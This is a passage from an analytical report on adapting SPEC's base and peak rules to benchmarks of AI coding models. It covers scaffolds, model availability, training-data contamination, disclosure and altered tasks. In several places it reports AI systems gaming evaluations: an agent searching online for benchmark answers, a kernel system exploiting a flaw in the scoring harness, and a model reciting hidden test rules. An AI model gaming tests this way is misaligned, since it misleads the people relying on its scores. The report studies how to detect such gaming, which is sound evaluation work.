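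The number of attempts should be grouped with the flags because a model may write a different program each time, whereas a compiler normally produces the same program from the same code and flags. SPEC runs each finished program three times and takes the median, or twice and takes the slower time. Reporting a model's best of five attempts is more like building five different programs and keeping the fastest.

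A counterpart for the suite is harder to find. Common flags restrain a tester because a SPEC suite contains programs as different as a chess engine and a Python interpreter. In all 250 KernelBench tasks, however, the model has to write a faster replacement for PyTorch code. A lab could write one scaffold with advice about kernels, use it on every task and truthfully say that its settings were the same throughout. A base rule for language models would therefore have to require the same settings across several dissimilar benchmarks.

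An experiment with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out, shows how narrow a scaffold can be. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had researchers build scaffolds around three of the games, then tested the scaffolds on other games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold from Duke University scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another game. Without the scaffold, it scored 0% on both.

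### Should every lab use the same scaffold?

Some leaderboards already compare models under one simple scaffold. SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, has a "bash-only" listing in which every model works through mini-SWE-agent, a basic loop that lets it type commands and read the results. The maintainers say they do not tune this setup to get higher scores. The full leaderboard for the same 500 tasks accepts any scaffold. The maintainers warn that results from the first and second major versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable.

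This resembles base and peak, but SPEC's base rule lets different testers choose different compilers and flags, as long as each tester uses the same flags for all programs in a language. The bash-only listing is more like making Intel and AMD use the same compiler with the same flags.

Requiring every model to use the same scaffold can badly understate what a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves instead of dropping them raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

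ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out setups made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. This is close to SPEC's requirement that vendors make their performance methods generally available and recommend them for other programs.

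ARC Prize now publishes two labelled results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. Both would count as base rather than peak results in SPEC's sense, because even the higher score uses the same general settings for every game.

The labels did not prevent confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard setup, and Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

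Coding benchmarks have the same problem. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on one of its benchmarks with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with the leaderboard's own scaffold. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, summarises an August 2026 study in which a model solved 72 of 169 bug-fixing tasks with a better scaffold, up from 43. The same scaffold helped three other models without retuning, so it seems to have been a general improvement.

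A base rule should therefore let each lab choose its own scaffold, as long as the scaffold is publicly available and the lab uses it for every task. A single scaffold for all labs is still useful to researchers who want to compare the models alone, but customers will probably use a model with the tools its developer recommends.

### Which version of the model counts?

A dispute in April 2025 showed why a benchmark needs a rule on availability. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had released a different version to the public.

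LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had already limited the leaderboard to models that other people could use. However, Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and no rule specifically forbade customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder.

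LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

The site, now called Arena, has since adopted stricter rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a lab that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model public within two weeks of the score, whereas SPEC allows three months for a compiler. If the tested and public versions differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one.

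These rules would have applied to Maverick only because Meta released a different version. If Meta had released the experimental version, its score could have stood, even though Meta had tuned it to please voters. Arena also lets labs test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit as many variants as LMArena has room to test. A lab can therefore still choose the variant voters like best and comply with the rules by releasing it.

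### Should base allow timing feedback?

SPEC excludes feedback-directed optimisation from base because it takes extra work from the user, but a coding agent can do that work itself. Anyone who uses such an agent can ask it to write a program, time it, find the slow part and try again. If base banned timing, the score would measure a worse way of working than the one available to ordinary users.

SPEC's rules for systems that optimise a program as it runs are a better model for this. SPEC considers some of these systems suitable for base because they adapt without special settings or user effort. It bans them from remembering a program between runs and requires testers to disclose the resources the systems use. If a 64-core machine reserves four cores for the optimiser, the tester still has to describe it as a 64-core machine. By the same reasoning, an agent could time its programs in base,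 but it would have to start each new attempt without notes from earlier ones, and the tester would have to report the time and computing it used for revision.

The main objection is that feedback has no natural limit. An agent that revises a program 800 times may beat one that revises it eight times just because its developer spent more. An agent that repeatedly receives scores from the benchmark's own harness can also find a flaw in that harness more easily, as Sakana AI's system did. Base rules could address both problems by setting a budget and letting the agent use only its own timer on the visible tests. Any budget would be arbitrary, but so was SPEC's old limit of four optimisation options.

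### Candidate rules

A base rule could read:

> The lab uses one released version of a model and one publicly available scaffold, with the same prompt, tools, reasoning effort and budget, for every task in several dissimilar benchmarks. The model may run and time its programs on the visible tests. It submits one program per task.

A peak rule could read:

> The lab uses the same released version of the model but may choose the scaffold, prompt, tools, reasoning effort and budget separately for each benchmark or task. The model may make any number of attempts and use the visible tests to choose among them. The lab publishes the base result next to the peak result.

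Three further conditions would apply to both base and peak. The prompt and scaffold must not contain solutions or check for particular tasks. The agent must not have access to the hidden tests or published answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper that introduced Princeton's leaderboard, found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving a task. Finally, the lab must publish its settings and costs.

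Existing benchmarks often do not meet the last condition. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined fully specified its test setup or reported costs.

The requirement to use one version of the model follows SPEC, which requires that a single configuration file can build every program. A tester therefore cannot install a compiler patch for one program and remove it for another. Similarly, a lab should not be able to fine-tune a separate model for each benchmark.

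### Two invented labs

Suppose a suite combines three public benchmarks, one each on kernels, Python libraries and databases. Two labs start with models that each solve 40% of the tasks in every benchmark when run with a general scaffold.

Lab S (for "scaffold") writes a special scaffold for each benchmark. Its kernel scaffold, for example, lists many ways to arrange data in a graphics processor's memory. With these scaffolds, the model solves 60% of the kernel tasks, 55% of the Python tasks and 50% of the database tasks, so its peak score is 55%.

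For base, Lab S must choose one scaffold. If it used the kernel scaffold everywhere, the model would still solve 60% of the kernel tasks, but the irrelevant advice might lower the other two scores to 30%. The average would be 40%, the same as with the general scaffold. The rule has worked as intended, because the 15-point gap between base and peak shows how much Lab S gained by adapting its settings to each benchmark.

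Lab T, for "training", keeps the general scaffold and trains its model on the public tasks from all three benchmarks. The model now solves 70% of those tasks in base, and 74% in peak after a little tuning. On new tasks of the same kinds, which neither lab has seen, it solves 45%:

| | Lab S | Lab T | Lab T's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, public tasks | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Peak, public tasks | 55% | 74% | 19 points |
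| New tasks, base settings | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

Lab T followed the base rule exactly. Its gap between base and peak is only four points, so a reader looking for signs of tuning would suspect Lab S. The same thing happened with xalancbmk, where Intel's compiler raised the base and peak results equally.

The base scores are also more misleading than the peak scores in this example. Lab T's real lead on new tasks is five points, but its lead is 19 points in peak and 30 in base. The base rule removed Lab S's advantage from tuning but not Lab T's. If buyers looked mainly at base scores, labs would have a reason to stop writing special scaffolds and train on the tasks instead.

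The 45% is invented, and the size of this effect depends on how well the training carries over to other work. Kevin, the model trained on KernelBench tasks, also improved a lot on similar tasks it had not seen. If Lab T's model had solved 68% of the new tasks, its base score of 70% would have been a good guide to its performance on them. A buyer couldn't tell from the base score which case applies, because it would be 70% in both.

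### Could base forbid training on the benchmark?

One reply is that the base rule should restrict training as well as settings. SPEC's ban on benchmark specials already goes beyond settings. Lab T's training seems to meet SPEC's Test A, because part of the gain depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. Lab S's search for good prompts looks more like flag mining, which SPEC allows.

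But Lab T could also appeal to Test B, since its model got better at independent tasks. For compilers, SPEC limits this defence by judging one optimisation at a time. A language model has no such separable parts, so nobody can simply switch off what it learned from one task and measure the difference. Lab T could repeat the training without the benchmark's tasks and compare the two models, but this would be expensive, and the comparison would measure only the tasks' combined effect.

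A ban on training with "benchmark-derived" material would have to define "derived". If a lab trains on the tasks themselves, the answer is clear. It is much less clear in cases like these:

- A lab has another model rewrite every task with new variable names and data sizes. The text is new, but the same optimisation solves it.
- It trains on the public history of NumPy, which contains some of the expert patches that GSO uses as reference solutions.
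- It writes new tasks by following the benchmark's published method.
- It trains on answers from another company's model, without knowing whether that model had trained on the benchmark.
- It trains on nothing related to the benchmark, but releases whichever version of its model gets the best benchmark score.
- It learns from the benchmark that its model is bad at adding up long lists of numbers, and collects more examples of that kind.

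Banning the NumPy history would be impractical. The developers made those improvements before they became GSO tasks, and later versions of NumPy generally include the faster code. A lab would have to remove much of a widely used library from its training data, which would make the model worse at ordinary programming. The last case is Mashey's third practice, using a benchmark to find and fix weak spots, which he thought was good. A ban that covered it would rule out one of the most valuable uses of benchmarks.

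*ARC-AGI-3* defines overfitting broadly, to include training a model on the public games or on large numbers of artificial lookalikes. But ARC Prize promises to discount such gains on its official leaderboard only "to the extent possible". It also tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push developers towards models that work well in general. That may help, but Intel's compiler special-cased xalancbmk even though Intel had many paying customers.

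A narrower ban would be easier to define. Labs could agree not to train knowingly on a benchmark's tasks, tests or reference solutions, or on anything made from them, and to disclose any training on lookalikes. This would rule out what Lab T did and would also cover the rewritten tasks. Limiting the ban to knowing use would excuse a lab that collected NumPy's history along with the rest of the public web, but also one that was careless about what it collected.

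Lab T could still write 10,000 imitation tasks, disclose them and claim a base result. Judges would then have to decide whether those tasks had taught the model to speed up code in general or only code that looks like the benchmark's. SPEC's committee faces a similar question when it asks whether an optimisation "reasonably" applies to other programs. But the committee can examine a single optimisation in a compiler, while Lab T's judges would have to assess a whole model.

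## Could outsiders check a lab's base result from what it discloses?

Outsiders could check most of the settings behind a lab's base result and could often rerun the test. But they could not tell from current disclosures whether the lab had trained the model on the benchmark's tasks, because labs describe their training data too broadly. Nor does anyone have a reliable way to isolate one benchmark's influence on a finished model. Benchmark owners also have much less power over AI labs than SPEC has over computer makers.

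### Settings are easy to disclose

SPEC requires testers to disclose all their settings. They must also run a SPEC program called sysinfo, which examines the machine, so readers do not depend entirely on the tester's description.

A lab can describe its prompts, scaffold and effort almost as precisely. For example, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the company ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 using its Claude Code scaffold in "bare" mode, with maximum thinking effort and 10 or 15 attempts per task.

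Such descriptions can contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally gave the wrong effort level for the model's best result on one benchmark, and the company corrected it after two days. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" six days after publication. A base rule with a fixed budget would depend on details like these. SPEC's members can demand the raw file from a run if they doubt the tester's description, but readers of a system card have no such right.

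### Training data is not

A list of compiler flags fits on a page, but OpenAI and Anthropic each train their leading models on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and keep most of the details secret.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, covering every stage from pre-training to post-training. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, that they used. They need only describe smaller datasets in general terms, and they do not have to reveal the exact mix.

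A benchmark is far too small to reach that threshold. A lab that uses public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens must name only those with more than 300 billion. If each of GSO's 102 tasks took up 10,000 tokens, including the expert's patch, the whole benchmark would be about a million tokens, roughly 1/300,000 of the threshold.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and does not mention benchmarks. It also says that OpenAI may use specialised models to generate training examples, including for coding. These examples could be ordinary programming exercises or many imitations of KernelBench tasks.

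Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Common Crawl and unnamed "specialized datasets available through platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace". Shetty and colleagues distribute GSO's tasks through Hugging Face and its harness through GitHub, so Anthropic could have written the same sentence whether or not it had trained on them.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have tried to find and grade all these summaries. On 12 January 2026, they could find only five (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, and another 46 are apparently missing. On a scale from A+ to F, GPT-6 Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's gets C and D+.

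The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises most providers for not saying which version of Common Crawl they used. Outsiders need the version to search the same web pages for a benchmark's tasks, but they still would not know which pages the lab had filtered out.

More careful compliance would not solve this problem, because the EU designed the summaries mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether the provider used any specific content. California's law has produced similar results so far. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and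 Anthropic gave only broad descriptions.

Labs sometimes reveal more in their system cards. Anthropic reported a score of 91.3% for Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems from mathematics papers posted in June 2026. It warned that the training data might include some of those papers and that it had not checked. A base rule could require labs to run this check and to state briefly, for each benchmark, what they searched for and what they found.

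Outsiders would still have to trust the lab's search of its own data. An auditor could repeat the search under a confidentiality agreement, much as the TPC's inspectors examine a database for stored answers. The auditor's search would probably find copies of the tasks but miss thoroughly rewritten ones.

### What can anyone isolate in a model's weights?

Anyone with a copy of a compiler can disassemble it, turning its machine code back into readable instructions, and look for names from SPEC programs. They can also compile several programs with two versions of the compiler and compare their speeds on one machine. If only one program's speed changes much, they can check whether the compiler treats that program as a special case.

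Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a hosted model, which runs on the lab's own computers. If the lab releases the weights, anyone can read them, but they do not divide into separate optimisations. Comparing versions helps a little. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included many more of Terminal-Bench's hidden rules than Kimi K3's did, which suggested that something in its post-training was responsible. But Moonshot had changed a great deal between the two versions, and outsiders could not undo one change and keep the rest.

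*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) partly separates memorised text from general ability by measuring how sharply a model's error changes when its weights move in different directions. Averaged over many examples, the directions that matter for memorised text are flatter than those that matter for general skills, and removing the flat ones makes the model recite less. However, this removes memorised text in bulk and does not single out what the model learned from one benchmark. The researchers also point out that a fact such as the capital of France is both memorised and general. The same is true of a good optimisation that a model first saw in an expert's patch.

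*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found in controlled experiments that memorised natural text becomes entangled with general language ability, which makes it hard to remove afterwards. The paper proposes giving each repeated passage an identifier that activates its own set of neurons during training. What the model memorises then tends to collect in those neurons, and a developer can remove it later.

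This method is the closest equivalent to a compiler switch, but the lab has to build it in before training. A lab that can identify a benchmark's text well enough to label it can usually just leave that text out of the training data. The method might be more useful for material that a lab has good reason to keep, such as NumPy's history, which contains some of GSO's expert patches.

Whoever controls training can also measure how much memorisation matters. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes families of models with the same design, data and training procedure, except for how strongly the training encouraged memorisation. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on examples the models had seen rose as that encouragement grew stronger. An outsider who has only one finished model cannot make this comparison.

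Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because a model may learn from a task without seeing its solution. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces what its authors believe is the first benchmark for detecting this systematically. They added half the problems from two mathematics competitions to the training of 7-billion-parameter models, so they knew which problems a detector should find, but nobody has that information for a commercial model.

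### Should an accidental leak disqualify a model?

Read literally, SPEC's ban on using prior information from a benchmark (Test A) would rule out almost any model trained on the public tasks, even if the lab had collected them by accident along with other web data.

That would probably disqualify most leading models. Anthropic filters benchmarks out of its training data, but still saw signs of memorisation in all three versions of SWE-bench that it checked for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the reference solution. Anthropic also found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data, even though it had filtered out the images.

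Outsiders can rarely establish a lab's intent, although judging labs by it would be fairer to them. For example, nobody outside Baidu knows how HumanEval got into ERNIE's training data. An accidental leak also misleads a buyer as much as a deliberate one. A lab's effort to prevent leaks is easier to document, since the lab can publish its filtering method, but the CharXiv case shows how much a serious filter can miss.

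The effect on the score matters most to a buyer, and labs can at least estimate it. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the model that wrote the patch had memorised the solution. Anthropic told this auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It then removed every problem on which any tested model looked suspicious at its chosen threshold. This removed 8 to 15% of the problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original lead was at least 9.5 points on each version of the benchmark, so at least six points remained.

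Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, which seems reasonable. It also acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder problems, because the older models did worse on the suspicious problems but Mythos Preview did not. Outsiders could repeat this check without the training data, since it needs only the model's patches and the reference solutions. But it would miss an optimisation if the model implemented a memorised idea with different code. It also would not work for KernelBench, which has no expert kernels to compare with the model's.

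A sensible rule would correct or withdraw a score according to the measured effect of any leaked tasks, and base any penalty for the lab on its conduct. A lab that finds a leak could publish a corrected score or none. Anthropic published no score for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, because many of the images were in its training data and it could not work out how much they had raised the score. A lab that knowingly trained on the tasks and denied it should lose the right to call any of its results "base" for some time.

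### Running the test again

SPEC expects other people to be able to reproduce a score, but a hosted model may not stay the same long enough. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had struggled to reproduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's best results on Terminal-Bench, including those from its own February tests, which had matched the published scores. Anthropic gave no explanation. Google might have changed the model, or its servers might have responded more slowly, which can lower scores on a benchmark with time limits.

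SPEC has a milder version of this problem. If a machine is already on sale and a firmware update slows it by more than 1.75%, SPEC encourages but does not require the tester to publish a new result. The machine's owner can at least look up the firmware version. Users of a hosted model may not know that it has changed, and if the lab withdraws the model, they cannot run it.

Outsiders cannot reproduce some results with the models and services available to them. Anthropic said that one of Mythos Preview's scores on long documents could not be reproduced through its public service because half the problems exceeded the service's length limit. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. If a base result requires a version that ordinary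 customers can use, the base score is Fable's 55.8%.

Chance also affects the score. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For Fable 5.1, *p* is 0.558 and *n* is 990 (15 attempts at each of 66 tasks), so the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. An outsider who tried each task only once would have a standard error of up to 6.1 points and could easily get 50% or 62%. The actual standard error would be lower, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

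With enough attempts, separate tests can agree quite well. Anthropic compared its own results with those on the benchmarks' public leaderboards:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's result | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
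| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most of them still exceed SPEC's 1.75% threshold, so a base rule for language models would need a wider tolerance.

Repeating a test can be expensive. Cursor found that Fable 5.1 at medium effort cost $3.53 per task on Cursor's own coding benchmark. At that price, 990 attempts would cost about $3,500, and more at maximum effort. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of 34 engineering tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task, so five attempts at each could take around 3,400 hours of running time. Rival labs and well-funded institutes can afford to repeat tests like these, but most customers cannot.

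Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download the weights. Someone who keeps the weights, scaffold and harness can repeat the test years later. If the lab also releases the base model from before post-training, outsiders can run the continuation test that exposed ERNIE.

But a successful rerun shows only that the lab measured the score honestly. Lab T, the invented lab that trained on the public tasks, would score 70% on every rerun. Similarly, anyone with the right version of Intel's compiler could have reproduced the inflated xalancbmk results.

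### Who can refuse a score?

SPEC has a paid licence that binds testers to its rules, registered names for its scores, such as SPECspeed®2026_int_base, and a committee of competitors to hear complaints.

GSO's developers gave up most of these powers when they released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A lab can download the tasks, train on them, run the harness and advertise the score without asking permission. The developers could put stricter terms on a new version, but the old copies would remain available. They also could not restrict the expert patches, which come from other people's projects.

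Leaderboard owners can still refuse or remove an entry. Arena removes a score if the tested model differs from the released one, and ARC Prize runs its own tests for its official results. This power depends on how much a lab wants to be listed, because the lab can publish its scores itself. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

MLCommons is better placed than most organisations to check a lab's base result, because it controls the MLPerf name and its submitters already review one another's code. But MLPerf's closed division makes everyone run the same model, so reviewers don't have to check training data. A benchmark that compares models can't do this, so MLCommons would need new rules and a way to examine each lab's training data.

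Independent testers can choose the settings themselves rather than leave them to the lab. Cursor measured the scores and costs on its own benchmark, and the company Proximal ran every model on FrontierSWE v2 in its own harness at maximum effort. Neither company could tell from its tests how the labs had trained their models.

Even a benchmark's owner may have to rely on a lab's promise not to train on the test problems. Epoch AI, a research group, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch held back some problems to test the models independently.

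### The case for disclosure anyway

SPEC also relies on testers to be honest, so it would be unreasonable to reject a base rule just because labs could lie. A specific false statement is also riskier for a lab than a vague one. If Moonshot had declared that it did not train Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench tasks, the evidence about hidden rules would have put it under pressure to explain itself. Staff who knew that such a declaration was false could also expose it. Labs can currently avoid these risks by making no declaration.

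Disclosure also allows later corrections, as it did for the xalancbmk results. Shetty and colleagues published the logs and transcripts of GSO runs in December 2025, so anyone with a better way to detect hacks can rescore the runs.

The EU summary could be useful in the same way, because providers have to name the commercially available models that generated their synthetic training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If somebody found that GPT-5.5 had memorised a benchmark, they would know to check GPT-6 Astra for the same problem.

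Some developers will accept stricter rules to make their scores credible. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, giving up a result it could have advertised. The AI Accountability Lab gives its highest grades to small developers of open models, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. If a developer publishes all its training data, anyone can search it for a benchmark's tasks. But buyers most need to check the highest scores, and the labs that have them keep their training data secret.

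## Could new or altered tasks expose tuning that a lab does not disclose?

New or altered tasks can show that a model does better on a public benchmark than on similar work, and an outsider can run such a test without knowing anything about the model's training. But a lower score on the new tasks may only mean that they are harder. Detecting a modest amount of tuning also takes hundreds of tasks, and good tasks are expensive to write.

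Testing a model on new or altered tasks follows the same idea as SPEC's Test B, which checks whether an optimisation also speeds up an independent program. Nobody can switch off what a model learned from one benchmark, so the tester has to change the tasks instead.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is:

gap = score on public tasks − score on new tasks

The new tasks should be unpublished but otherwise match the public ones, with the same kinds of code, about the same amount of work and the same scoring.

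Lab T, the invented lab that trained on the public tasks, solves 70% of those and 45% of new ones, a gap of 25 points. If each set has 100 tasks and the model tries each task once, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100)

This comes to about 6.8 points. The gap is nearly four times as large, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Difficulty is a more likely cause of a drop in scores. Suppose the new tasks are harder, and the score of Lab S's model, which was not trained on the benchmark, drops from 40% to 30%, while that of Lab T's model drops from 70% to 35%. Subtracting Lab S's 10-point drop from Lab T's 35-point drop leaves 25 points. This removes the effect of difficulty only if the harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is a strong assumption, since a weaker model may lose more.

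The subtraction also adds Lab S's sampling error to Lab T's, which raises the standard error to about 9.4 points. That is small enough to detect an excess of 25 points but not one of eight. For eight points to equal two standard errors, each set would need about 550 tasks, or somewhat fewer if the two models tend to fail the same tasks. GSO has 102 tasks, SWE-Perf 140 and SWE-fficiency 498, according to Chen and colleagues. By this calculation, GSO's public set is too small to reveal an eight-point excess, however many new tasks it is compared with.

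The comparison also needs a model that was definitely not tuned to the benchmark. A model released before the benchmark can't have trained on it, but may score too low to be useful. The models in GSO's original paper, for example, scored so low that their scores could not drop much on new or altered tasks.

A small gap between scores on the public and new tasks does not prove that a lab kept the benchmark out of its training. If Lab T had trained its model on 10,000 imitations of the public tasks, the model might do equally well on new tasks of the same kind. Its scores might then mislead buyers, though not those whose work resembles the tasks. Testers could catch such narrow tuning by making the new tasks less like the public ones, but a drop in score would then be weaker evidence of tuning, because any model may do worse on unfamiliar work.

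### One benchmark, two sets of tasks

FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, shows how unequal the drops can be. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for several models on the previous tasks and the new ones:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
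| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by less than five points on the old tasks and leads by almost 22 on the new ones. Someone looking for tuning would start with the models at the bottom of the table.

However, Cognition also made the benchmark harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter. Some models may just be worse at large changes. The table is useful to a buyer because it shows that the old scores didn't predict well how these models would handle bigger jobs, but it can't show why.

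### Altered tasks

Altering a public task reduces the problem of unequal difficulty, because most of the code stays the same. Christopher Glaeser tested compilers this way in 1996 with his variations on eqntott. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied the same method to coding agents in MaxxBench, published in October 2026. They took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase file names.

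DeepSWE is a good choice for exposing undisclosed tuning. Epoch AI says that the company Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the software projects. A model therefore can't have learned the solutions from a project's history, as it could with GSO. But DeepSWE is public, so a lab could still have trained on its tasks or on imitations of them.

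*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models, using four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about four points, so neither drop is probably due to chance.

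The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. That is plausible, but an extra requirement also gives a model one more thing to get wrong, so even a model that had never seen DeepSWE might lose points. Somebody could check this by making the same kinds of changes to unpublished tasks. If scores fell just as far on those tasks, the changes themselves would be responsible.

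The results also don't show which of the two models was more tuned. Kimi K3.1 Pro recited rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests, but its drop here was not clearly larger than DeepSeek's. The difference was 2.5 points, with a standard error of about six points.

A single failure on an altered task is very weak evidence of tuning, because models are inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on groups of four closely related prompts that people find simple. The best five models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly, but on average they got all four prompts in a group right only 85.8% of the time. Much of this inconsistency is chance, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed 88.5% of the time. Such inconsistency can't explain an average drop across 89 tasks, because it would lower scores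 on the original tasks as well.

On an altered task, the type of mistake may be stronger evidence of tuning than the number of mistakes. When R40 Research edited a Terminal-Bench task to contradict one of the task's hidden rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule. A lower score can have many causes, but a model that has never seen the public version is unlikely to give the answer that was correct in that version, unless that answer is also the usual convention.

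The same approach could work for code optimisation. Suppose an expert sped up a program by storing the result of a slow calculation, which helps because the public test repeats the calculation with the same input. An altered test could use a different input every time, so the stored result would be useless and the model would have to speed up the calculation itself. If the model stored the result anyway, it might be recalling the expert's patch. Storing results is a common programming habit, so one case would prove nothing, but the same thing happening on 30 altered tasks would be hard to explain as habit.

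### New sizes for old kernels

With kernels, testers can alter the input without changing the task. KernelBench tests each task with a single input configuration. Sakana AI's paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* argues that this makes KernelBench unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels. The paper's own benchmark, robust-kbench, has several input configurations and starting states for each task. It can also test the backward pass, the part of the calculation that a neural network needs only during training.

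The researchers also ran their kernel-writing system on KernelBench's 200 easier tasks. The kernels ran 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch on average, but only 1.49 times as fast after tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. Some of the excluded kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast. The drop shows how much a few bad tasks can inflate an average, but not how well the remaining kernels would run at other sizes.

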